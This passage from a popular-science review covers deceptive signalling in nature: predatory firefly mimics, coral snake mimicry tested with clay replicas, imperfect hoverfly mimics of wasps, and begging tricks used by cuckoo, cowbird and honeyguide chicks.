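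She also passes some of the steroids to her eggs. In the feeding experiment, the eggs of unfed females contained almost none. The team also analysed eggs from 13 females caught in the wild. Three clutches had about as much lucibufagin as those of females that had eaten two males, five had an amount that suggested one male, and five had no more than the eggs of unfed females. Many of the wild females had therefore probably caught one male or none, although some might have caught more if the researchers hadn't collected them.

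How well lucibufagins protect the eggs depends on the predator. *Photuris* females also make their own repellent and put it in all their eggs. Ants and ladybird larvae rejected nearly all the eggs, with or without lucibufagins, while earwigs rejected fewer. When the team put each substance on harmless moth eggs, lucibufagin deterred all three predators, but the females' own repellent didn't deter earwigs.

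Predatory fireflies also have to survive their prey's lucibufagins, steroids that block an enzyme essential to animal cells. *Predatory fireflies and their toxic firefly prey have evolved distinct toxin resistance* (2023) reports that both *Photuris* and its prey have evolved highly resistant forms of the enzyme. The predators have also developed a specialised diet. None of the 11 females in Lewis and colleagues' feeding trials would eat the flies, grasshoppers or other non-firefly prey they were offered.

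### The danger to males

A male firefly's flashes can attract a predatory female even when she isn't imitating anything. In *Energy and predation costs of firefly courtship signals*, Woods, Hendrickson and colleagues set out traps with lights that flashed like courting *Photinus greeni*, alongside dark traps. Of the 218 *Photuris* they caught, only four were on dark traps, and 96% were female, according to Scientific American's *The Cost of Bearing Lanterns*. Faster flashing significantly increased the risk of attracting a predator.

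Flashing took little energy by comparison. It raised a firefly's energy use by about 37%, to less than the firefly uses when walking. *Photinus* females prefer males that flash faster and longer, so something other than energy probably keeps males from flashing more. Sara Lewis, who led the research, told Live Science that she suspects predators are the reason (*Firefly's Flash Can Bring Sex or Death*).

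The traps measured eavesdropping, since the *Photuris* females flew to the light instead of luring males. Faust, De Cock and Lewis (2012) report in *Thieves in the Night* that *Photuris* females also attack fireflies in flight and steal wrapped ones from spiders' webs. A male could reduce the risk from eavesdroppers by flashing less, but a mimic waits for him to approach, so his best protection against her is to be careful about which answers he follows.

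Maquitico and colleagues measured how often mimics succeed in a Mexican pine and oak forest, where *Photuris lugubris* females hunt *Photinus palaciosi*, a smaller firefly whose males flash in synchrony. Over about three weeks in 2023, they made 92 observations of hunting females, each lasting until the female left or stopped answering males. In 83 of them, the female exchanged signals with at least one male. The more exchanges she had, the more males came within 5 centimetres, the distance from which females usually attack. But only nine observations (9.8%) ended in a catch.

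The females were good at attracting males but poor at catching them. This percentage counts observations rather than males, so it can't be compared directly with Lloyd's capture rates. Females often attracted several males, so each male's risk of capture was lower than the percentage. Lack of appetite doesn't explain the poor capture rate, since 15 of 16 females attacked *P. palaciosi* males when confined with them.

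The true success rate may have been somewhat higher. The nine catches don't include four females the team found already eating a male, and the team probably missed others that had caught one early in the evening. They also didn't mark the females, so they may have watched some of them on more than one night.

Males often stayed in the air within a metre of the predatory female, exchanging signals for several minutes without coming closer. Those that landed tended to approach slowly. They fly directly to females of their own species and walk up to them faster. When a predator moved towards a male, he usually dropped several centimetres, and she didn't follow. Maquitico and colleagues didn't count the drops, but said in the paper's published reviews that virtually every escaping male they had seen in three years did this.

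The predatory females press their lanterns against a leaf, which may hide how much larger they are than a *Photinus* female. They usually switch off their light shortly before attacking.

Males may hesitate because generations of predation have made them cautious, or because the predator's answer doesn't look quite right. The team has not yet published a detailed comparison of the two species' signals. The two species are known to live together only in the forest, but *P. palaciosi* also lives in places with no *Photuris*. If males there were equally slow to approach a false answer, this predator would be unlikely to have caused their caution.

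Some males survive after the predator has seized them. In Lewis and colleagues' trials, captive *Photuris* ate 60% to 76% of the males of three *Photinus* species within a day, but only 12.5% of *P. pyralis* males. Many of the surviving *P. pyralis* had bite marks. When bitten, they release thick white blood that sets into a sticky mass on the attacker's mouthparts. But the blood can't be the whole explanation, because *P. carolinus* males bleed the same way and the predators ate most of them. *P. palaciosi* doesn't appear to bleed like this.

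### *Photuris* males that imitate prey

Once a *Photuris* female starts to hunt, she pays less attention to the flashes of males of her own species. Lloyd discovered in 1980 that some of these males imitate the males she hunts. In his 2018 book, he describes several *Photuris* species whose males add the flash patterns of prey species to their own. If a female responds with the false answer she uses to lure that prey, the male switches to his own species' pattern. Lloyd proposes that this helps the male find a hunting female and induce her to mate.

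The switch is good evidence that the male is looking for a mate, but not that the trick gets him more matings. It could work only if hunting females were still willing to mate. In Mexico, Maquitico and colleagues saw five males mate with hunting females, one of which abandoned a half-eaten *Photinus* to do so. It is also unclear whether the deceived female loses anything, since there was no prey for her to catch and she may benefit from another mating. The switch is therefore mimicry, but not necessarily hijacking.

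### A spider that uses its captives as bait

An orb-weaving spider, *Araneus ventricosus*, apparently uses captured fireflies to lure others. Males of its prey, *Abscondita terminalis*, attract females with several pulses in a row from two lanterns, while females attract males with single pulses from their one lantern. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *Spiders manipulate and exploit bioluminescent signals of fireflies* that the spider makes trapped males flash like females, which draws more males into the web. Popular Science reports in *Spiders may be hacking firefly signals to trap dinner* that trapped males gave single pulses from only one lantern when the spider was present. According to Scimex's *Spiders make trapped male fireflies imitate females and lure in their friends*, the researchers observed 161 webs, which caught more males when the spider was there.

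Here the captive male sends the false signal but the spider benefits, whereas in most mimicry the sender benefits. The spider repeatedly wraps and bites the males, but nobody has established whether its venom, the bite itself or something else changes their flashing.

Biologists had long suspected that trapped fireflies might act as bait. Lewis and colleagues saw many *P. carolinus* males continue to flash after spiders wrapped them in silk, and one web caught seven males in a night. Males of that species give steady single flashes when in distress. If *Abscondita* males do the same, their distress flashes might happen to resemble a female's signal without the spider altering them. But a male stuck in an empty web should be in distress too, so the change in flashing when the spider is present suggests that the spider's handling of the male plays a part.

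## When does looking dangerous protect a harmless animal?

Looking dangerous can protect a harmless animal because predators risk more by ignoring a true warning than by trusting a false one. A bird that ignores a true warning may be stung or worse. If it trusts a false one, it loses only a meal, whereas a male firefly that trusts a false signal can lose his life. The disguise works only if predators avoid the animal it imitates, and they have less reason to do so where that animal is rare or missing.

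According to PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It's Venomous*, the edible butterflies that Bates studied in the Amazon changed their appearance when their foul-tasting models did. This is what one would expect if birds were eating the poorer mimics. Darwin had few good examples of natural selection at the time, and he wrote to Bates that his paper was "one of the most remarkable and admirable ...", as quoted in *Mimics without models* (Pfennig and Mullen, 2010).

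### Learned and inherited aversions

Bates's explanation requires predators to avoid a harmless species because a similar-looking one harms them. In 1935, Mostler tested this on laboratory-raised birds that had never met a wasp. According to *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, the birds at first eagerly attacked bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and the flies that resemble them, but after an encounter with a wasp they avoided even rather crude mimics. The more recent *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis* found that lizards also ate fewer of the mimics, which were relatively palatable ants, after experience with the better-defended ants they resemble.

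The American biologists Jane and Lincoln Brower ran the best-known feeding experiments. In the 1950s Jane Brower gave captive jays monarch butterflies, which contain poisons from the milkweed they eat as caterpillars. Jays that had learned to refuse monarchs also refused viceroys, which are orange and black butterflies that look much like monarchs. Textbooks later presented the viceroy as a standard example of a harmless mimic.

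The viceroy, however, is not a harmless mimic. Ritland and Brower (1991), in *The viceroy butterfly is not a batesian mimic*, found that viceroys were as unpalatable as monarchs and significantly more unpalatable than queens from representative Florida populations, another species they supposedly imitated. The butterflies therefore share a genuine warning, which biologists call Müllerian mimicry. Brower, Brower and Collins had already studied this kind of resemblance among tropical butterflies in *Experimental Studies of Mimicry. 7*. The jays' behaviour still shows that birds extend an aversion from one butterfly to another that looks like it, but it couldn't show that the second butterfly was harmless, because a bird that refuses a butterfly on sight doesn't taste it.

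A predator can't learn from an encounter that kills it. The coral snakes of the Americas have a venom that can paralyse the muscles used in breathing, and most have rings of red, black and yellow or white. Pfennig and Mullen describe experiments in which two tropical birds, the turquoise-browed motmot and the great kiskadee, avoided wooden rods with red, yellow and black rings without having learned to do so. Inexperienced striated herons likewise avoided a venomous sea snake but not harmless snakes or eels. They did so even when they came from places without sea snakes, so predators can inherit an aversion to a danger they never meet.

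### Too many mimics

Each time a predator eats a mimic without being harmed, the warning becomes less effective for both the model and other mimics. If the aversion is learned, a few harmless meals make the predator more willing to attack the next animal with that pattern. If it is inherited, predators with a weaker aversion get more food, and where the dangerous species is rare, few of them die from attacking it. They leave more offspring, and the aversion fades over generations. Mimicry should therefore protect best when mimics are rare relative to their models, an effect biologists call frequency dependence.

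Jane Brower demonstrated learned avoidance with caged starlings in 1960. She offered them bitter and edible mealworms with identical markings, in various proportions. The smaller the share of bitter mealworms, the more of the edible ones the starlings ate. Mimics can also harm the animal they imitate. In *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy*, birds that had learned to avoid pictures of ants also met edible "spiders" that resembled ants. By the second day, the birds that saw ants of uniform colour were attacking the ants more often.

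It's less certain that the proportion of mimics matters. In experiments with a fixed total number of prey, adding mimics means removing models, so either change could explain the result. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* separated the two effects in a computer simulation. Protection for both species depended on the number of models, not on the ratio of mimics to models, and mimics often did the models no harm. If real predators behave like this, extra hoverflies do wasps little harm as long as the number of wasps stays the same.

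Evidence from the wild is harder to interpret. *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population* (Shine, Brown and Goiran, 2022) reports an 18-year survey of harmless turtle-headed sea snakes in New Caledonia. The snakes are black, banded or an intermediate grey-banded form. More new snakes of a given form joined the population when that form was unusually rare, and fewer when it was unusually common. Frequency-dependent mimicry would produce this pattern, but so would predators that concentrate on whichever form they see most often, even if no form resembled anything dangerous.

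### Clay snakes in coral snake country

The harmless scarlet kingsnake of the southeastern United States has nearly the same rings as the venomous eastern coral snake, but its range extends much farther north. If the rings protect it by resembling a coral snake's, they should not protect it where there are no coral snakes. Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig (*Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, 2001) tested this in the Carolinas, and in Arizona with a different kingsnake and coral snake.

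Researchers made about 1,200 model snakes out of clay, according to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001). One type had a kingsnake's rings and another was plain brown. The third had the kingsnake's colours in lengthwise stripes, to check whether predators avoid anything colourful. The researchers set out all three types together at each of 40 sites. Coral snakes lived at 14 of the 24 sites in Arizona and at 8 of the 16 in the Carolinas.

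Clay keeps tooth marks, so the team could collect the clay snakes weeks later and see which ones carnivores had bitten. Karin Pfennig scored the bites without knowing where each snake had been. If predators had ignored pattern, about a third of the attacks would have been on ringed snakes. Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine, reports that the share in Arizona was about 13% where coral snakes lived and about 50% where they didn't. It gives 65% for the part of North Carolina without coral snakes. But in *Snake Study Supports Survival of the Mimics*, David Pfennig told Wong that the share in the Carolinas was about 50% outside the coral snake's range and 6% inside it.

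Whichever figures are right, ringed snakes were attacked less often than expected by chance near coral snakes and more often than expected away from them. Where coral snakes are absent, the rings seem to be a liability, probably because they make a harmless snake conspicuous. The share of attacks on ringed snakes also rose gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes become scarcer.

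David Pfennig suggested that predators in the two parts of North Carolina may be born with different aversions. That is plausible over the roughly 80 kilometres he had in mind, but some of the Arizona sites were at most about five kilometres apart. Coyotes and bears easily travel that far, so inherited differences between neighbouring sites seem unlikely. Learning, or different predator species at different altitudes, would explain the Arizona result more easily. The experiments on inherited aversion also involved birds, whereas the study counted bites by mammals.

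### Where a good copy matters

A harmless snake may need only a rough likeness to a coral snake where coral snakes are common, because attacking any ringed snake there is very risky. Where coral snakes are rare, attacking a doubtful case is less risky, so only close mimics should benefit. The best mimics should therefore live at the edge of the coral snake's range. Harper and Pfennig (2007), in *Mimicry on the edge*, compared Florida, where coral snakes are common, with southern North Carolina, the northern limit of their range. Museum and published records contained an average of 2.6 coral snakes per kingsnake in Florida counties but only 0.4 in North Carolina counties.

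As predicted, the North Carolina kingsnakes were the better copies. The proportions of red and black on their backs did not differ significantly from those on coral snakes, but the proportions on Florida kingsnakes did. The researchers then put out 300 clay snakes in each state. A third were close copies of a coral snake, a third had too much red and yellow and too little black, and a third were brown.

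In North Carolina, carnivores attacked 21 of the 300 clay snakes. On average, 12.5% of the attacks at a site were on good copies, compared with 41% on poor copies and 47% on brown snakes, so the predators avoided only the good copies. In Florida, they attacked only nine clay snakes, and good and poor copies each received half of the attacks. That fits the idea that precision doesn't matter there, but the brown snakes should have received most of the attacks if the rings protected the copies, and they received none. Nine attacks are too few to show either that precision doesn't matter in Florida or that the rings gave no protection.

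Studies that use clay replicas generally record few attacks. When predators bite fewer than one in ten, most of the replicas yield little information, because a replica without bite marks may have frightened off a fox, or no fox may have passed. *Evaluating the utility of camera traps in field studies of predation* therefore used cameras beside clay coral snakes in Ecuador, Mexico and North Carolina to record animals that came close and left without biting.

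Replicas also don't move or smell like snakes, and their results apply only to the predators that bite them. The Pfennigs' team probably missed many hawks because it put most of its snakes in woodland. Which predators are present can change the result. In *Variation in predator species abundance can cause variable selection pressure*, birds of prey generally attacked snake replicas with a viper's zigzag less than replicas without it. But where common buzzards were abundant, the zigzag replicas were more likely to be attacked, so an experiment in such an area could suggest that warning patterns don't work.

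Replica experiments can show which patterns local predators bite more often under natural conditions. The comparison is fairly reliable here because these teams set the patterns out side by side. But bite marks don't show whether the predators learned or inherited their preference, or how much longer a live kingsnake survives because of its rings.

Much of this evidence comes from David Pfennig and his colleagues, and other researchers have not always obtained the same result. *Predator-based selection and the impact of edge sympatry* found that, in Honduras, predators at the edge of the coral snakes' range attacked mimetic replicas significantly more than camouflaged ones. A broader comparison, *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes* (Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues, 2016), supports the mimicry explanation without relying on clay replicas. It combined data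 on the distribution, colours and ancestry of all snake species in the Americas, and found that harmless snakes' shifts to mimetic colours tracked the presence of coral snakes.

Many ringed snakes live where there are no coral snakes, which is odd if the rings are a liability there. About 60% of the scarlet kingsnake's range lies outside that of its model. Pfennig and Mullen informally surveyed 12 butterfly and snake mimicry systems in the United States and Canada and found that the mimic's range extended beyond the model's in ten. The scarlet kingsnake may have spread north within the past 10,000 years, and interbreeding with southern snakes could keep reintroducing the rings. Other mimics may remain where their models have died out, or meet predators that learned elsewhere to avoid the pattern.

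### Better mimicry after the model disappeared

The Sandhills of North Carolina, a region of pine savannah, used to have a few coral snakes. Nobody has collected one there since 1960, although snake specialists visit often. Scarlet kingsnakes are still common. With no coral snakes left to bite them, predators should gradually lose their aversion to the kingsnakes' pattern, and the kingsnakes should come to resemble coral snakes less closely.

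For *Rapid evolution of mimicry following local model extinction*, Akcali and Pfennig (2014) photographed 27 Sandhills kingsnakes collected between the 1970s and the early 2010s. They measured how much of each snake's back was red and how much was black, combined the two into one score, and compared it with the average for five coral snakes from the Sandhills. The kingsnakes had become more like coral snakes. Snakes from the 1970s tended to have larger black bands, while in recent ones the red and black bands were closer in size. The year of collection accounted for about 22% of the variation in resemblance. Christopher Akcali told Scientific American's *Snakes Mimic Extinct Species* that he didn't believe the data at first.

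Akcali and Pfennig's explanation has two parts. First, predators' aversion to coral snakes can outlast the snakes. A predator that wrongly avoids a kingsnake loses one meal among many, whereas one that bit a coral snake might have died. Selection for the aversion was therefore strong in the past, selection against it is now weak, and few generations of predators have passed since the coral snakes disappeared. Second, because coral snakes had always been rare in the Sandhills, predators there could attack poor mimics at little risk and avoid only good ones. As long as they keep doing so, they remove the least accurate kingsnakes and the population's mimicry keeps improving. Akcali and Pfennig call this "evolutionary momentum" and expect the mimicry to break down eventually.

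Harper and Pfennig's experiment with clay snakes supports both parts. In 2006, North Carolina predators still avoided good copies of coral snakes and attacked poor ones, more than four decades after a coral snake was last recorded in the Sandhills. Predators that wander in from places with coral snakes might also help maintain the aversion.

The trend is less secure than the explanation. Only three of the kingsnakes came from the 1990s and three from the 2010s, and the analysis left out one outlier. There were too few kingsnakes from before 1960 to include, so the improvement may have begun while coral snakes were dying out. As controls, Akcali and Pfennig examined 23 kingsnakes from the Florida panhandle, where coral snakes remain abundant, and 82 Sandhills corn snakes, which have red and black blotches but don't mimic coral snakes. Neither group changed significantly, which makes a general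 effect of habitat or climate less likely. But the researchers tested each group's trend separately and didn't report whether the trend in Sandhills kingsnakes differed significantly from the one in Florida.

Biologists have seldom seen mimicry evolve this quickly. *Rapid evolution of a Batesian mimicry trait in a butterfly* cites the kingsnakes as the only earlier direct example and reports a second, a swallowtail whose wing pattern changed after a new model species arrived.

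### Why hoverflies make imperfect wasps

Hoverflies are harmless, and many have yellow and black markings. A few species could pass for wasps, but others plainly have a fly's short antennae and thick waist. Inaccurate mimics generally suffer more attacks than accurate ones, but fewer than prey with no resemblance, according to *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*. Selection should therefore keep improving the resemblance, unless something weakens or opposes that selection.

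Small flies may resemble wasps only roughly because eating them isn't worth the risk of a sting. A predator that gains little from a small meal will leave an insect alone even if it only might be a wasp, so a rough likeness protects a small fly almost as well as a good one. Biologists call this relaxed selection. Alternatively, a fly might benefit from looking a little like several stinging species instead of exactly like one. Or the flies may look imperfect only to people, if their predators have poorer eyesight or notice different features.

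*A comparative analysis of the evolution of imperfect mimicry* (Penney, Hassall and colleagues, 2012) compared these and other explanations across 38 hoverfly species and ten species of bees and wasps. Twenty-one volunteers rated resemblance from photographs of each fly beside a wasp, a honeybee and a bumblebee, and the researchers calculated a separate resemblance score from body proportions, colours and markings.

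The two measures agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.56), and trained pigeons in earlier work had ranked hoverflies much as people did, so the differences in accuracy aren't just a human illusion. But results from pigeons may not hold for every predator, and the volunteers saw the flies only from above. Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry* that a predator may approach from the side or from below.

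No hoverfly in the sample looked intermediate between two or more models, although the several-models hypothesis requires such intermediates. Penney and colleagues also found no support in 11 field surveys for the common belief that poor mimics are more abundant than good ones.

Larger hoverflies were better mimics. Body size had a correlation of 0.68 with the volunteers' ratings and 0.63 with the calculated score, and the relationship held after the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. Being as big as wasps didn't in itself raise the larger flies' scores, because the volunteers saw all the insects at the same length and the calculated score used proportions instead of absolute size.

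Relaxed selection predicts this, since a large fly is a better meal and gives a predator more reason to look closely. Other explanations remain possible. Accurate mimicry might have disadvantages, for instance if a different colour pattern would keep the fly warmer. Predators might also recognise small flies by their size and eat them however wasp-like their markings are, so better markings wouldn't help. Penney and colleagues considered this last explanation, but noted that predators don't distinguish mimics from models perfectly by size.

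### Printing the missing mimics

Studying how predators would treat a fly more wasp-like than any that exists requires artificial flies, which Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) made for *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They photographed real insects from 36 angles, built digital models and blended them so that a fly's shape, colour, pattern and size gradually became those of the common wasp, *Vespula vulgaris*. The team started with three different flies (one that doesn't resemble a wasp, one moderate mimic and one good mimic) and made forms of each that were 25%, 50% and 75% wasp. They then printed the models in coloured plastic.

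Wild great tits in a wood near Cambridge learned to choose small dishes by their lids. Dishes with a printed fly on the lid held a mealworm, while those with a printed wasp were empty. After three weeks of training, the birds chose the fly in 88% of their early visits. The team then added the blended forms, all with mealworms. Within about ten days, the birds opened every kind of mimic significantly earlier than the wasps, even those that were 75% wasp. To a person, the best of these mimics look considerably more like the common wasp than any living hoverfly does.

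Birds can therefore tell real hoverflies from wasps if they have enough practice and reason to try. They had both in this experiment, where the insects sat still and a mistake wasted only a little of the bird's time. A real wasp stings, so a bird that could tell the two apart nine times out of ten might still avoid both. The experiment rules out poor eyesight in birds as a general explanation for imperfect mimicry, but it doesn't show how selective birds are when a mistake could get them stung.

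A second experiment tested the several-models hypothesis by adding a solitary wasp, *Argogorytes mystaceus*, as another sign of an empty dish. Some printed insects were halfway between the two wasps. Others differed from the common wasp by the same amount in the opposite direction, away from the solitary wasp. The birds chose the halfway forms no later than the others, so resembling both wasps gave no added protection. Protection depended only on the distance to the nearest wasp. However, all these birds could meet both wasps. An intermediate fly might still benefit where some of its predators know one wasp and some know the other.

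Some wasp-like features matter more than others. Researchers trained 30 newly hatched chicks to expect food from a fly and none from a wasp, then varied shape, colour, pattern and size separately. The chicks attacked everything, but hesitated longer at wasps, with a median of 1.28 seconds against 0.86 for flies. Wasp-like colour had the most consistent effect on this hesitation. There was some evidence that size also had an effect, although the sizes differed by at most 2 millimetres. Shape and pattern had weaker effects, so a hoverfly with the right colours may gain little from a wasp's narrow waist. The chicks' response to size also gives some support to the idea that predators can pick out small hoverflies whatever their markings.

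Taylor and colleagues also tested the series from the non-mimetic fly to the wasp on spiders and praying mantises, which, like birds, prey on hoverflies.

| Predator | Number tested | Measure of protection | Least wasp-like form that did about as well as the wasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great tit | Wild birds, 3,071 presentations | How late the bird opened the dish | None, even at 75% wasp |
| Jumping spider | 9 spiders, 57 presentations | Fewer aggressive acts | 75% wasp |
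| Praying mantis | 8 mantises, 40 presentations | Delay before attacking | 50% wasp |
| Crab spider | 50 spiders, 50 presentations | Fewer aggressive acts | 50% wasp, with a less clear trend |

A partial likeness to a wasp may be enough to protect a fly whose main enemies are mantises or crab spiders. The reason may be limited perception, since mantises have poorer colour vision than jumping spiders. But the predators were also trained differently. The birds had learned only that wasps meant no food, while the mantises and spiders had learned to associate wasps with an unpleasant experience, which gives an animal good reason to avoid doubtful cases however well it sees. Because all three invertebrates had the same unpleasant experience, comparing jumping spiders with mantises gives better evidence of a real difference between predators than comparing mantises with birds.

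## How do cuckoos and other brood parasites get strangers to feed their young?

A bird can skip an insect that might be a wasp, but it can't be as cautious about feeding its chicks, because they may starve while it hesitates. About 1% of bird species reproduce only as brood parasites (Folk, 2025, *The evolution of brood parasitism in birds*). Many lay eggs that resemble the host's, which helps only until the chick hatches. The chick then needs food for weeks from adults that evolved to feed a different species.

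### What parents respond to

When a parent arrives with food, its chicks stretch up, open their brightly coloured mouths and call. Reed warblers, small songbirds that often raise cuckoos, adjust how much food they bring based on both the open mouths, or gapes, they see and the calls they hear (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999, *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*).

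Feeding chicks in response to their open mouths and begging calls normally works well for parent birds. A larger brood shows more open mouths and makes more noise, and a chick begs harder when it is hungry, so parents that respond to these signals bring more food to nests that need more. They don't have to count their chicks or remember when each one last ate. They also don't have to check whose chicks they are feeding, because in most nests the chicks are their own.

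Begging also influences which chick gets the food, although it is a crude guide to hunger. In *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* (Redondo and Parejo-Pulido, 2026), an observer scored 934 feedings in 24 broods of spotless starlings in Spain. Chicks that had gone longer without food begged sooner and stretched higher. But together these two cues would have reduced a parent's uncertainty about how long a chick had gone without food by only 3% to 4%. In the laboratory, chicks reached the most upright posture in 19% of displays half an hour after a meal and in 48% after an hour and a half. The posture helps to separate very hungry chicks from recently fed ones but is little help with those in between.

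Starling parents took about four seconds on average to give a chick food, and they favoured the chick that begged first. Over hundreds of visits, even crude information can direct more food to hungrier chicks. But parents that decide so quickly, from a few conspicuous features, can be exploited by any chick that displays those features strongly.

Extra begging also seems to do a chick little harm. Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, made starling chicks beg more while keeping their food constant, and found no harm to their health. If that is true of other species, the physical effort of begging won't do much to stop a parasite from exaggerating its need.

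### A cuckoo that sounds like a brood

The common cuckoo lays one egg in a host's nest. Within hours of hatching, while still naked and blind, the chick pushes out the host's eggs and any chicks. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reports that the hosts feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, and that it grows to six times their weight. Reed warblers seldom reject a cuckoo chick for looking wrong, so its main problem is getting enough to eat. *How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* (Kilner and Davies, 1999) reports that one cuckoo grows at about the same rate as a brood of four reed warblers. But the cuckoo has pushed out the other chicks, whose gapes and calls would have prompted the parents to bring more food.

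In 1998, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether a cuckoo chick gets so much food because of its size. They replaced each reed warbler brood with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed this chick much less than they would a cuckoo chick, at about the rate for one of their own young.

The cuckoo chick also calls unusually fast. A single reed warbler chick gave about 0.3 calls a second and a whole brood could produce about 3.6, while a lone cuckoo chick gave about 5.6. The blackbird and thrush chicks gave only about one. When the researchers played recordings of a cuckoo chick through a loudspeaker beside a single blackbird or thrush, the warblers brought as much food as they would have to a real cuckoo. Recordings of a reed warbler brood had the same effect.

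Any sound from the loudspeaker might have stimulated the parents, so the team also played calls at nests with ordinary warbler broods. Parents brought more food when they heard the calls of a cuckoo or a whole brood, but not those of a single warbler chick. The chick beside the speaker looked the same with and without the recording, so together these tests are strong evidence that the cuckoo gets the extra food because of its call.

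Warblers may hear the cuckoo chick's call as several chicks or as one extremely hungry chick. Biologists call the second possibility a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated version of a natural signal that gets a stronger response than the original. Blair (2024), in *Begging Call Mimicry and Host Manipulation by Brood-Parasitic Honeyguides*, points out that experiments on cuckoos haven't specifically tested one explanation against the other. Imitating a brood makes more sense in evolutionary terms. One chick can use only so much food, however hungry it is, so parents would have had little reason to evolve a response that brings it a brood's worth.

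The cuckoo's bright red gape doesn't explain how it gets fed by robins, dunnocks and reed warblers, although biologists also long supposed that the colour was a supernormal stimulus. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, reddened the mouths of some host chicks and found that these three hosts gave them no more food than other chicks. In an experiment with great tits, parents did give red-mouthed chicks about twice as much food, but the difference was clear only in nest boxes with a window, so colour may matter to some parents in good light.

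Kilner and Davies found that the cuckoo chick's begging varies with its hunger, so it gives the warblers some information about when the chick needs food. If the call imitates a brood, though, it misleads them about how many chicks there are. The hosts bring the cuckoo about as much food as they would bring an average brood of their own, although they can bring more for a while if researchers add chicks to the nest. Davies suggests that overworking the hosts may not benefit the cuckoo, because it depends on them for weeks and they haven't evolved to keep up a higher rate.

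A warbler chick would gain less from rapid calling than a lone cuckoo, which gets all the extra food, because the warbler would have to share it with nestmates that made no extra effort. Faster or louder begging could also attract predators, which Dearborn (1998) discusses as a possible limit on exaggeration.

### False gapes

The chick of Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, studied in Japan, also removes the host's young and has to get enough food alone. It has a patch of bare yellow skin on each wing that looks to people much like the inside of its mouth. When a parent brings food, the chick raises a wing and shakes the patch. Tanaka and Ueda argue in *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (2005) that this makes one chick look like several.

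The hosts sometimes mistake the patch for a mouth. *Yellow wing-patch of a nestling Horsfield's hawk cuckoo Cuculus fugax induces miscognition* (2005) reports that parents tried to put food on it. When Tanaka and Ueda covered the patches with black paint, the chicks received less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*.

Painting over the patches showed that they help, but the paint hid a bright, moving spot as well as a resemblance to a mouth. As with butterfly eyespots, being conspicuous might matter more than the resemblance. *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* compared the two signals as the host, the red-flanked bluetail, would see them. The patch should be more visible to the bluetail than its own chick's gape, but noticeably different in hue. That difference may not matter much in a dark nest, and the misplaced food is good evidence that parents sometimes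 treat the patch as a mouth. Painting the patch another conspicuous colour would help show how much the resemblance adds.

Even if the hosts see extra mouths, they may not adjust their feeding to the number. In *Equivocal Responses of Feeding Parents to Experimental Brood Sizes*, Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2016) changed the number of chicks in nests of a hawk-cuckoo host and found no clear-cut response. The patches might instead work by making a single chick's display more stimulating.

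The chicks of greater and lesser honeyguides, two African birds, kill the host's young with sharp hooks on their bills. Each chick then receives as much food as a whole host brood, apparently while sounding like only one chick. Earlier work had concluded that honeyguide chicks imitate several chicks at once, but Blair compared greater honeyguides with little bee-eaters, and lesser honeyguides with black-collared barbets, and found that each parasite matched the pitch and timing of a single host chick.

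Blair also considered whether a rougher call might make one chick sound more desperate, as rough cries do in many mammals. The honeyguides tended to sound rougher than single host chicks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Recordings that imitated the pattern of loudness changes in the lesser honeyguide's call didn't appear to increase feeding by barbets. It is still unclear how honeyguides get so much food.

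### Using the host's own chicks

Unlike the cuckoo, which has to imitate a brood, the brown-headed cowbird of North America can use a real one to get more food. It usually leaves the host's chicks alive, even though they compete with it for food. In 2004, Rebecca Kilner, Joah Madden and Mark Hauber found that cowbird chicks grew faster with host chicks in the nest than without them, because the host's young caused the parents to bring more food.

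Sharing the nest with host chicks helps a cowbird chick only if it gets more than an equal share of the larger food supply. Suppose the parents bring 8 insects an hour to a lone cowbird and 18 to a cowbird with two host chicks. An equal share would be 6, so the cowbird would be better off alone. If it got twice as much as each host chick, it would get 9, which is 1 more than it would get alone.

Shares of that size do occur. Dearborn found that cowbird chicks got about twice as much food per hour as the indigo bunting chicks in the same nest. They seem to have done this by exaggerating signals that bunting chicks also use, and he found no support for the idea that they begged in a novel way. With other hosts, the cowbird's size may matter more. Davies cites a study of yellow warbler nests that attributed the cowbird's success to competition between chicks rather than to a supernormal stimulus.

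A cowbird may itself also increase the amount of food that parents bring. Blair describes a study in which prothonotary warblers fed broods containing a cowbird more often than other broods, even after the researchers allowed for the total weight of the chicks. Something about the cowbird other than its weight must have increased the feeding, probably its begging. But Dearborn and Lichtenstein note that cowbird chicks don't always manipulate their hosts successfully.

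### Copying the young of one host

*Vidua* finches also grow up beside the host's chicks, but their hosts, African grassfinches, are more selective about which chicks they feed. Grassfinch chicks have elaborate spots and colours inside their mouths, which differ greatly between species but little within them. When experimenters altered these markings, parents gave less food to chicks that looked odd. A *Vidua* chick whose markings don't match the host's can therefore go hungry even when the parents bring plenty of food.

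Jamie and his colleagues measured how closely the parasites matched their hosts at a site in Zambia. They photographed chicks' mouths in visible and ultraviolet light and estimated the colours a finch would see. They trained a statistical model on the mouth colours of ten local grassfinch species, gave it the parasites' colours, and recorded which species it assigned them to. They did the same with the begging calls of eight species. If the parasites' calls were no more like their own hosts' calls than like those of the other species, the model should have assigned about one call in eight to the right host.

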